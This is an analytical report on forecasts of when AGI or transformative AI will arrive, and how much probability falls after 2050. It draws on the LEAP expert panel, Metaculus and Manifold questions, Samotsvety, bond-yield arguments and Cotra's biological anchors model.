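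Teams also argued for deferring to other forecasters, citing Metaculus, Karnofsky's estimates, the AI Impacts survey and the work of Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model. One team reasoned that these people had thought about the problem for longer, so it made sense to move toward their views unless there were strong arguments against them. Yet the same team thought the Metaculus forecasters were underestimating how hard it is for one system to generalize across tasks. Because participants had seen these sources, the tournament's figures are not independent of them, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

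The arguments about breakthroughs and inputs have held up less well than those about war and regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts have underestimated AI progress since 2022, superforecasters more so.

### A larger panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions about once a month. *Introducing LEAP* lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute chose the experts for their standing in their fields, so they aren't a random sample of any profession.

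The first three rounds give little sign that a panel of computer scientists would have answered differently from this one, in which more than a third of the experts work on policy. The institute compared the four professions in pairs on each question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8 percent. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent.

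Individual experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to the uncertainty that each expert expressed. A median from this panel therefore hides a good deal of both.

### What "by 2050" leaves out

In the AGI forecast from its eighth round, made in April and May 2026, the panel gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement comes by then, the quartiles for its date are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Each of these five outcomes therefore has a 20 percent chance: agreement before 2039, between 2039 and 2050, between 2050 and 2065, between 2065 and 2100, or not before 2100.

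| When a majority agrees that AGI exists | Probability (derived) |
| --- | --- |
| By 2039 | 20% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% |
| 2066 to 2099 | 20% |
| Later or never | 20% |

The last three rows add up to the 60 percent beyond 2050. In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median forecast of AGI by 2050, which leaves out the last row.

The error from multiplying two medians depends on whether the experts rank in the same order on both answers. Suppose three experts give 90, 80 and 40 percent for AGI this century. Assuming it arrives, they give 80, 50 and 20 percent for its arrival by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50, and their product is 40 percent. Multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives 72, 40 and 8 percent, which also have a median of 40. If instead the expert who says 90 also says 20, the one who says 80 says 80 again, and the one who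 says 40 says 50, the products are 18, 64 and 20 percent. Their median is only 20, although the medians of the two original answers haven't changed.

Real experts are probably closer to the first case, because people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century are likely to expect it late if it does arrive. When the two rankings match exactly, multiplying the medians introduces no error, so 40 percent by 2050 is a reasonable estimate.

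The superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80 percent that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2047. If their conditional probability rises after the median year as fast as the experts' does, it reaches 55 percent by 2050. Multiplying by 0.80 gives a 44 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and a 56 percent chance that it does not arrive by then.

In 2022 the superforecasters put 25 percentage points more probability on the years after 2050 than the experts did, and now they put about 4 points less. The judge, the definition and most of the experts have changed since then, so this comparison can't show by itself which group changed its forecasts. But in the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth round, the panel answered the same question about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate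 Silver. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters now also expect faster progress on one near-term measure. They expect that by 2028 AI will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030.

Forecasts using Silver's scale also give a rough estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. The scale's ninth level is for a "technology of the millennium", and the institute has used the Industrial Revolution as an example. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI will reach the ninth or tenth level by 2040, and the superforecasters gave 31.5 percent. These forecasts imply that the probability of arrival after 2050 is at most 65 to 69 percent, and probably well below that, since AI could also reach those levels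 in the 2040s. The experts' 35 percent by 2040 is also higher than their 20 percent for AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but the higher figure for transformative AI is consistent with Karnofsky's expectation that AI could transform the world before it matches people at everything.

The panel is much less optimistic about economic growth. In the tenth round, in June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to assume rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That is more than double the recent rate, but a third of the 15 percent that some forecasters use to define transformative AI. The same experts gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach at least 10 percent.

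### Which definition of AGI?

The announcement of the eighth round defines AGI in two ways. The main text uses the 90th-percentile test, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost. A footnote defines the AGI arrival date as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The footnote's definition sets a higher standard of performance, since beating the best person at a task is harder than beating the 90th percentile. It is easier to meet in other ways, because it sets no limit on cost and allows a system to fail in a few occupations if it does well on the vast majority of tasks overall. It isn't clear which definition would produce the later date. The main text is more detailed and presents its criteria as the ones respondents saw, so its definition is the better description of what the 60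 percent refers to, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat that figure as approximate.

### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

The panel forecast when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which can differ from when it actually exists. The institute words some of its questions this way because it needs a definite result to score forecasts and reward accuracy. Nobody can directly measure whether a system counts as AGI, but a vote provides a definite result.

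An earlier question shows how this approach can go wrong. In the first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description was the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote might give that candidate a 90 percent chance of winning the election.

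Bouchard also imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0 or 100 percent, so a person who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely might answer 100. A co-author of the report replied that the report's question relied on the panel's collective judgment, and that its unusual form made it possible to reward accurate answers.

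Whether the two numbers match depends on how the institute scores the answers and on how reliable the panel is. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the share that the forecaster expects on average:

expected share = P × s₁ + (1 − P) × s₀

Here P is the probability of rapid progress, s₁ is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and s₀ is the share who would choose it anyway. The result is sure to equal P only if the panel is unanimous and right, with s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. That is nearly true in the volcano example, so the best answer under this rule is 51 percent. It may be far from true for a vaguer question. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is only 10 percent likely, and expects s₁ to be 80 percent and s₀ to be 15 percent, should answer 21.5 percent. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out during a long questionnaire.

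The institute accepted the criticism and, by early December 2025, had reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This figure was never a probability of AGI, so calculations for 2050 should not use it as one.

The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake because forecasters estimate the probability of a definite event, that more than half of the panelists will agree. The majority could still be wrong or late. The institute has planned rounds of the panel only through 2028, so a forecaster considering the 2060s must also imagine who the panelists will be by then.

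Agreement that AGI has arrived may well lag behind its arrival, because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and checking all of them would take time. People also disagree about what present systems can do. Bouchard thought the institute's slow scenario for 2030 described AGI or something close to it, while the report's author said that some people believed AI had already reached AGI in 2025. If the majority agrees five years after AGI arrives, arrival by 2050 corresponds to agreement by 2055. Interpolating between the experts' quartiles gives a conditional probability of 58 percent for 2055, or 47 percent after multiplying by 0.80. The experts' probability of AGI arriving after 2050 would then be 53 percent instead of 60.

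## What do Metaculus and other forecasting platforms say?

In the second half of 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave roughly a 10 percent chance that the first general AI system would arrive after 2050, far below the figures from the researcher survey and the expert panel. But when asked when AI will transform the world or multiply economic growth, Metaculus users give a chance of about 40 to 60 percent to dates after 2050.

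### How a date question works

A Metaculus user forecasts when something will happen by drawing a probability curve over a range of dates. The user can combine up to five bell-shaped curves and set the weight of each, so someone who thinks AI will either succeed soon or stall can draw one hump around 2029 and another around 2070. Most questions about distant events also let users put probability beyond the end of the range. Metaculus combines everyone's forecasts into a "community prediction", a median in which recent forecasts count for more. It displays the median date, the lower and upper quartiles (the dates by which the event is 25 and 75 percent likely) and the probability beyond the end of the range.

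A few strong doubters hardly move this median, whereas they can shift the averaged curve of the researcher survey. About 1,900 people have answered the general AI question, but recent forecasts count for more, so the date can move by years within a few months if the most active users change their minds.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site collects only a single total probability for all dates beyond a question's upper limit. Someone who expects AGI in 2210 therefore gives the same answer as someone who expects it never to arrive. The FAQ also shows that users gain little from thinking hard about late dates. A user's score is averaged over the question's whole planned life, with zeros for any time left after the event happens. The general AI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so if the event happens in late 2030, scores will cover only about 6 percent of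 that period. If it hasn't happened by 2050, no user will have received any points by then for expecting a late date.

### What three dates reveal about 2050

The cumulative view of the Metaculus graph shows the community's probability of arrival by 2050. People who cite Metaculus usually give only the median and perhaps the quartiles, which narrow that probability to a range. For example, if the upper quartile falls before 2050, the probability of arrival after 2050 is less than 25 percent.

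Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. A simple one is that the odds of a late arrival fall as a fixed power of the waiting time:

odds of arrival after t years = (m / t)^β, with β = ln 3 / ln(q / m)

In this formula, m is the number of years from the forecast to the median, and q is the number of years to the upper quartile. The formula gives even odds at m and odds of one to three at q, as it should. It doesn't use the probability left beyond a question's last date, so that probability can serve as a check. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 1.4 percent beyond 2199, and the formula gives 1.6 percent.

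### General AI and weakly general AI

The general AI question requires a single system to pass four tests. Three are nearly the same as in the 2022 tournament's date question: the two-hour Turing test, the questions from many fields of expertise and the programming problems. The fourth replaces *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a stored copy of the page from March 2026, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or do something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware. The pass mark for the expert questions is an average of 90 percent, and the judges in the Turing test can exchange images and audio files with the system.

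80,000 Hours considers the four tests too strict in one way and too lax in another. Robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so the car test could delay the date even if AI were already doing most remote work. But a system could pass all four tests without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

| Reading of the general AI question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Probability beyond 2050 (derived) |
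| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 16% |
| Autumn 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 20% |
| June 20, 2026 | Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 | 15% |
| July to October 2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 10% |

The autumn 2025 reading appears on the page of a related question by the user Anthony (2020), and the June reading comes from Metaculus' list of AI questions. For the latest reading, which Metaculus displayed between July and October 2026, m is about 4.2 years and q about 10.1, so β is about 1.25. The end of 2050 was about 24.3 years away, so the odds of a later arrival are (4.2 / 24.3)^1.25 = 0.11, which is a probability of 10 percent.

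All four upper quartiles are before 2050, so the probability of arrival after 2050 was below 25 percent throughout, and it halved in about a year. The median had already moved much closer since 2020, when it was about 50 years away.

The weakly general AI question has four easier tests. The system must pass a shorter Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam) and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. In the latest reading, the median was September 2027 and the quartiles were September 2026 and November 2029. The formula gives a 4 to 5 percent probability of a date after 2050.

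The true figure is probably somewhat higher. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 2.3 percent probability beyond 2200, three times what the formula gives. A curve drawn through the upper quartile and that 2.3 percent puts about 8 percent after 2050. Oddly, the share beyond 2200 was larger than the 1.4 percent for the harder question. Some users may doubt that any developer will bother to meet these exact conditions, such as limited practice at an old video game, however capable AI becomes. Some of that share may also be noise, since the same forecast put 0.1 percent on dates before March 2020, already long past.

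Metaculus users are even more confident that a machine will match humans in an exam. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) proposes a contest between a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. According to a copy of the rules in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, expert interviewers question all four for two hours, and everyone may use the internet. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave parity before 2040 a 96 percent chance, which leaves at most 4 percent for the years after 2050.

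### Questions about transformation and growth

Far fewer people have answered the questions on AI's effects. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had 155 forecasters, a median of June 2037 and an upper quartile of May 2059. Linear interpolation between those dates gives a 35 percent probability of arrival after 2050, and the formula gives 31 percent. Forecasters put 11.1 percent on arrival after 2100, so roughly two thirds of the probability after 2050 fell in the second half of this century.

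By October 2025, after eight more people had answered, the median was May 2042 and the upper quartile was January 2069, which implies a 38 to 42 percent probability of arrival after 2050. The most recent median available is May 2040, from a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored in February 2026. Longterm Wiki summarizes the event as AI that can compress decades of progress into years, which is looser than the Industrial Revolution standard.

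WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether such a doubling would happen before 2050, so the forecast needs no interpolation. In October 2025, the 92 forecasters gave it a 43 percent chance, which leaves 57 percent for later or never.

Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year. This threshold resembles one Ajeya Cotra used to define transformative AI. As the Metaculus user nostramus quotes her, the Industrial Revolution made the world economy grow about ten times as fast, so a comparable change now would raise growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent. At that pace, output would more than double within four years. However, her definition concerns what AI could do if businesses used it wherever it was profitable. The Metaculus question requires the growth to happen, so AI that met her definition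 in 2048 would come too late to count.

On another question, forecasters predict when world output will first exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. The median forecast was January 2055 as of October 2025. By February 2026 it had moved to October 2059, with a lower quartile of August 2038. Interpolating from the February figures gives a 58 to 60 percent probability that this will happen after 2050.

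| Event on Metaculus | Date of reading | Forecasters | Probability beyond 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine matches graduate students in an exam | Nov 2025 | 2,800 | at most 4% |
| Weakly general AI | Jul–Oct 2026 | 1,800 | 4–8% (derived) |
| General AI | Jul–Oct 2026 | 1,900 | 10% (derived) |
| Transformative AI | Oct 2025 | 163 | 38–42% (derived) |
| World output doubles in four years | Oct 2025 | 92 | 57% |
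| World output 30% above its previous peak | Feb 2026 | 114 | 58–60% (derived) |

The forecasts put general AI in the early 2030s and the growth only in the 2050s because many users doubt that the growth will follow at all. By October 2025, 174 people had answered the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). They put the chance of growth of at least 30 percent in at least one of the following 15 years at 58 percent. The autumn 2025 forecast implies about an 80 percent chance of general AI by 2050, so the chance of both AI and growth by then would be 0.80 × 0.58 = 46 percent. That is close to the 43 percent for a four-year doubling, but slightly too high because the 15 years can run past 2050.

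The answers aren't all consistent, though. A group of 65 users expected output to jump 25 percent above its previous peak only 3.4 years after AGI, which would put the jump in the late 2030s. They may have been considering only cases in which rapid growth follows AGI. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so each question draws a different small group, and some of the difference between the rows of the table may come from who replied.

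### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with an unusually good record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. On January 21, 2023, the group met to update its AGI forecast at Epoch AI's request. Epoch AI later rated the updated forecast the best of the judgment-based forecasts in its review.

The group defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who is in the top 5 percent for general knowledge and can consult experts. The system passes if at least half of the judges find it more human than at least a third of the human contestants. The forecasters agreed to follow the spirit of this test rather than its exact wording.

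Samotsvety (2023) published eight individual forecasts. The average probability of AGI was 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. That leaves 37 percent for after 2050 or never, with 18 points between 2050 and 2100 and 19 for later or never. Combining the forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds also gives 63 percent by 2050. The individual probabilities for after 2050 or never ranged from 25 to 56 percent.

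The forecaster who left 25 percent for after 2050 had a median of 2034, and gave AGI a 75 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and only 78 percent by 2100. This person put the chance of AGI ever arriving at between 80 and 90 percent, because a catastrophe might permanently prevent it. Most of the probability left after 2050 is therefore the chance that AGI never arrives.

Samotsvety's previous forecast gave AGI a 32 percent chance of arriving by late 2042 and a 73 percent chance by 2100. The group attributes the increase since then to spending more time on the subject, gaining experience with new AI systems, and relying less on historical base rates and more on imagining how progress would unfold year by year. It also warns that members with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to take part.

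These figures are nearly four years old. Eli Lifland, one of the group's leaders, later worked on the *AI 2027* forecast for superhuman coders, but that event is narrower than AGI, and the forecast doesn't include a new group figure for 2050.

### Why prediction markets rarely reach 2050

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Most contracts on the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket settle within months or a few years. A contract on 2050 would tie up a trader's money for 24 years. At 4 percent interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2050 is worth 39 cents today. Unless the exchange paid interest on the stake, even someone certain of winning would pay no more than that, and the price would reflect interest rates as much as beliefs about AI. Traders would also have to trust the exchange to exist in 2050.

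Manifold uses play money, so it can offer longer contracts, but the range of its main AGI market, *AGI When?*, ends in 2050. The market therefore doesn't measure how much probability its roughly 1,100 traders would give to later years.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a much smaller market with 23 traders, runs to 2100. It uses the same tests as Metaculus and displays an expected year of about 2036. An expected year limits the probability of late dates, because every late date pulls the average up. If arrival before 2025 is impossible, the probability of arrival after 2050 can be at most (2036.4 − 2025) / (2051 − 2025) = 44 percent. Reaching that limit would require all the remaining probability to fall in 2025, so the traders' probability must be well below it.

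Prices in such small markets are hard to take seriously. In April 2025, the 14 traders in Manifold's market *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* gave a 22 percent chance that world output would multiply by more than 100 in a single year before 2050, and a 35 percent chance that it would do so before 2100. That growth rate is hundreds of times higher than the rate in any usual definition of transformative AI.

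Growth of 30 percent in one year before 2043 is a better test of the platforms, because both have forecasts for it. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* stood at 45 percent in July 2025, with 30 traders. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet against such growth, and in December 2024 the 37 forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave him an 84.4 percent chance of winning, which implies about a 16 percent chance of the growth. Metaculus' separate question on the date of such growth, which also had a small crowd, implied about 34 percent by 2043 in October 2025, roughly double the figure from less than a year earlier.

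### Interest rates as a forecast

In January 2023, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) on heavily traded 30-year government bonds shows whether investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in the future or expect AI to kill them. If investors believed either, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

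A standard equation in economics expresses this:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, δ at zero and θ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Thirty-year real rates in the United States were below 2 percent in January 2023, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

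The same reasoning gives a rough figure for 2050. If money repaid after transformative AI arrives is worth almost nothing to the lender, because the lender will by then be either very rich or dead, a bond that matures at the end of 2050 is valuable only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. If the probability of its not having arrived is S, the bond's price falls to roughly S times what it would otherwise be, and its yearly interest rate rises by at most −ln(S) / 24. The maximum rise is 9.6 percentage points for S = 10 percent, 2.1 for 60 percent and 0.4 for 90 percent.

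Low real interest rates are therefore hard to reconcile with investors being nearly sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2050. But they don't show clearly whether investors put the probability of arrival after 2050 at 60 percent or 90 percent, because government borrowing and ordinary changes in growth can also move rates by a percentage point or two.

The main objection is that bond prices may not reflect investors' considered views about AI. An investor who expects transformative AI in 2040 can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree before then. The investor bears the cost of the position while waiting, and once transformative AI arrives, the profit may hardly matter. A few convinced investors with limited money may therefore be unable to move the price set by pension funds and insurers. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish reply that anyone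 who thinks the market is wrong can gain without waiting for others to agree, by borrowing cheaply now and spending the money.

Expecting AI could also lower interest rates. Workers who think machines will replace them might save more, because their savings would soon be their only income.

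## What does the biological anchors model say?

In 2020, the biological anchors model gave a 54 percent probability that the computing power needed to train transformative AI would become affordable only after 2050, or never. The same model gives 80 percent when superforecasters' predictions about prices, spending and algorithms replace the original ones. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who built the model at Open Philanthropy, revised her own probability for arrival after 2050 to 40 percent. Computing power and training methods have since improved much faster than either set of predictions implied.

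The biological anchors model covers one route to transformative AI, training a single very large model with methods like those of 2020. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a model that would be transformative if run in many copies. It treats training compute as the main obstacle, and Epoch AI gives two reasons for this. Many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power, and training compute has grown far more since 2010 than algorithmic efficiency has.

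### Six guesses at the compute required

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. It compares the training of an AI model with six quantities taken from biology. Each of these "anchors" gives a probability distribution for the compute needed, which spans many orders of magnitude.

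Three of the anchors concern a neural network that does somewhat more computation than a brain. For these, the compute needed for training is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does in one "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in a second. Cotra estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that the model would do ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because nature's designs tend to be more efficient than ours. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values. She estimates it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. K × P^α is the number of training examples. In one of her calculations K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

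H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets that information almost at once. A model that learns to manage a company might have to wait months. This is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she splits it into three ranges:

- a short horizon, from 1 second to about 17 minutes;
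- a medium horizon, from 17 minutes to about 12 days;
- a long horizon, from 12 days to about 32 years.

For the middle of the medium range, 8.8 hours (3.2 × 10⁴ seconds), the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor, which combines a range of values for each factor, is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably selected animals for that ability over whole generations, so a training process that selects for it may also need months or years of experience per example. But the horizon could be shorter, because human feedback can reward an action long before its consequences are known, and a model can build a long plan from short reasoning steps. Cotra thought such shortcuts would probably reduce the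 horizon to hours or days.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, about as many as the human genome has bytes (750 million). The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes, not all possible brains. Cotra was skeptical because, if the anchor were right, training a network to pick up new video games as fast as a person does would have cost only about $2 million in 2020, and nobody had managed it. On the ordinary neural-network assumptions, it would have cost about $200 million.

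The remaining two anchors are direct estimates of computation that don't use the formula. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, from birth to age 32, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this lifetime total by about a thousand, since AI systems already needed far more experience than a person to learn the same things. For evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that does 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

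| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10²⁸ FLOP rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra adjusted the distribution to reflect that no one had yet built transformative AI. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft*, with about 10²³ FLOP for roughly $1 million. If that amount or a little more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore ruled out amounts below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of amounts from there up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution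 and 10 percent of the short-horizon one.

The weights are her judgments. She thought it 80 percent likely that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, though she could see how someone might put it at a third. For the last row, she considered 25 percent defensible but saw no case for 50. By her estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the earliest animals with neurons, so evolution looks like a wasteful way to find intelligence.

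### From a requirement to a year

The probability for a given year is the share of these distributions that a developer could afford by then:

F(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[Rᵢ(t) ≤ D(t) × S(t)]

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, Rᵢ(t) is its requirement in year t, D(t) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and S(t) is the most anyone would spend on one training run. The last row of the table adds nothing to the sum.

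In Cotra's model, D starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years, up to a limit of 10²⁴. S starts at $1 billion in 2025 and at first also doubles every 2.5 years. It slows as it nears 1 percent of the output of the largest national economy, then grows with that economy at 3 percent a year. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, traces the 1 percent to the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which Cotra used as a guide to the most a country would spend on one technology.

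Better algorithms lower the compute requirement. Cotra assumes it halves every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor and every 2 years for the most demanding anchors, reasoning that there is less waste left to remove if AI is already close to the compute it needs. She also caps the total gain at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

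Take the median of the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 75 million times too little. Twenty years allow for eight doublings of computing per dollar, eight doublings of spending and ten halvings of the requirement:

- a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2⁸ ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP;
- a developer will spend $1 billion × 2⁸ = $256 billion;
- the training run needs 3 × 10³⁴ / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³¹ FLOP.

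US output was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the spending limit would be around $440 billion by 2045. That would buy 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, just short of the requirement, and the budget would be large enough a few months later. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, the chance that a transformative model is affordable passes 50 percent in about 2045.

By the same arithmetic, the median requirement becomes affordable around 2029 for the lifetime anchor, in the late 2030s for the short horizon, in the mid-2040s for the genome, in the early 2060s for the long horizon and in the late 2070s for evolution. Cotra's full calculation combines all the anchors and puts the probability of transformative AI at about 8 percent by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

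### Which parts put probability after 2050

Of the 54 percent beyond 2050, 32 points fall between 2050 and 2100 and 22 points later or never. The long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the weight on "none of these" together hold only 35 percent of the probability. Even if none of that became affordable before 2050, at least 19 points would have to come from the four cheaper anchors. Most of those points must come from the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight and a median only about five years before 2050. Dismissing the evolution anchor as absurd, as many readers did, would still leave most of the late probability in place.

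The model gives some weight to "none of these", the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Cotra assumed that in this case transformative AI won't arrive this century, but her spreadsheet reduces the weight from 10 percent in 2025 to 3 percent in 2100 to allow for a breakthrough. If the weight started at 25 percent, the probability that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2050 would rise from 54 to about 62 percent.

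Growth in affordable compute also slows in the later decades. While spending is still doubling every 2.5 years, affordable compute grows a thousandfold in about eight years, counting better algorithms. After spending reaches its limit, in about 2047 in this simplified version, the next thousandfold increase takes 11 years. Once algorithms have also reached their limit, a thousandfold increase takes 23 years. In the late 2070s, computing per dollar reaches its maximum too, and after that only economic growth increases affordable compute. The model can therefore spread a large part of its probability thinly over the second half of the century, even though it starts with rapid exponential growth.

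### Cotra's own forecast

Affordable compute isn't the same as transformative AI, and Hadshar quotes Cotra on the difference. The model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. It probably underestimates the chance by around 2075, since researchers may well have found an entirely different route by then. Cotra couldn't tell which error would be larger for dates 10 to 50 years ahead, so she used the output as a rough estimate. The year 2050 was then 30 years away and falls in that middle period, so her caveat weakens the 78 percent for 2100 much more than the 46 percent for 2050. Her overall median was 2050, a round number close to the model's 2052.

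In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15 percent chance of arrival by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her reasons were that a less capable system might be transformative, that training on short horizons looked more promising, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. The probability of arrival after 2050 fell only from 50 to 40 percent. Most of the change was a shift from the 2040s to the 2030s.

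She has since shortened her timelines again. Her later figures come to a 25 percent chance by 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2031 or 2032, but for a milestone considerably weaker than transformative AI. They don't include a probability for 2050, so the 40 percent from 2022 remains her last direct figure. It is probably well above what she would say now.

### The same model with superforecasters' inputs

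Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had forecast computing prices, the cost of the largest AI experiment and progress in algorithms. Hadshar put the median answers of 31 or 32 superforecasters into Cotra's spreadsheet without changing its anchors or weights.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
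| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 3 percent by 2030, 20 percent by 2050 and 61 percent by 2100. That leaves 80 percent beyond 2050. This share is 68 percent with the most aggressive inputs, taken from the ends of the superforecasters' 90 percent ranges, and 93 percent with the most conservative ones.

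Spending growth made the largest difference, followed by falling prices. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, it grows from $35 million to only about $300 million by 2050, while with Cotra's inputs it reaches the limit of roughly $500 billion. Hadshar explains that many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Cotra instead asked how much the largest companies could raise if they thought a transformative model was within reach, and worked backward from there.

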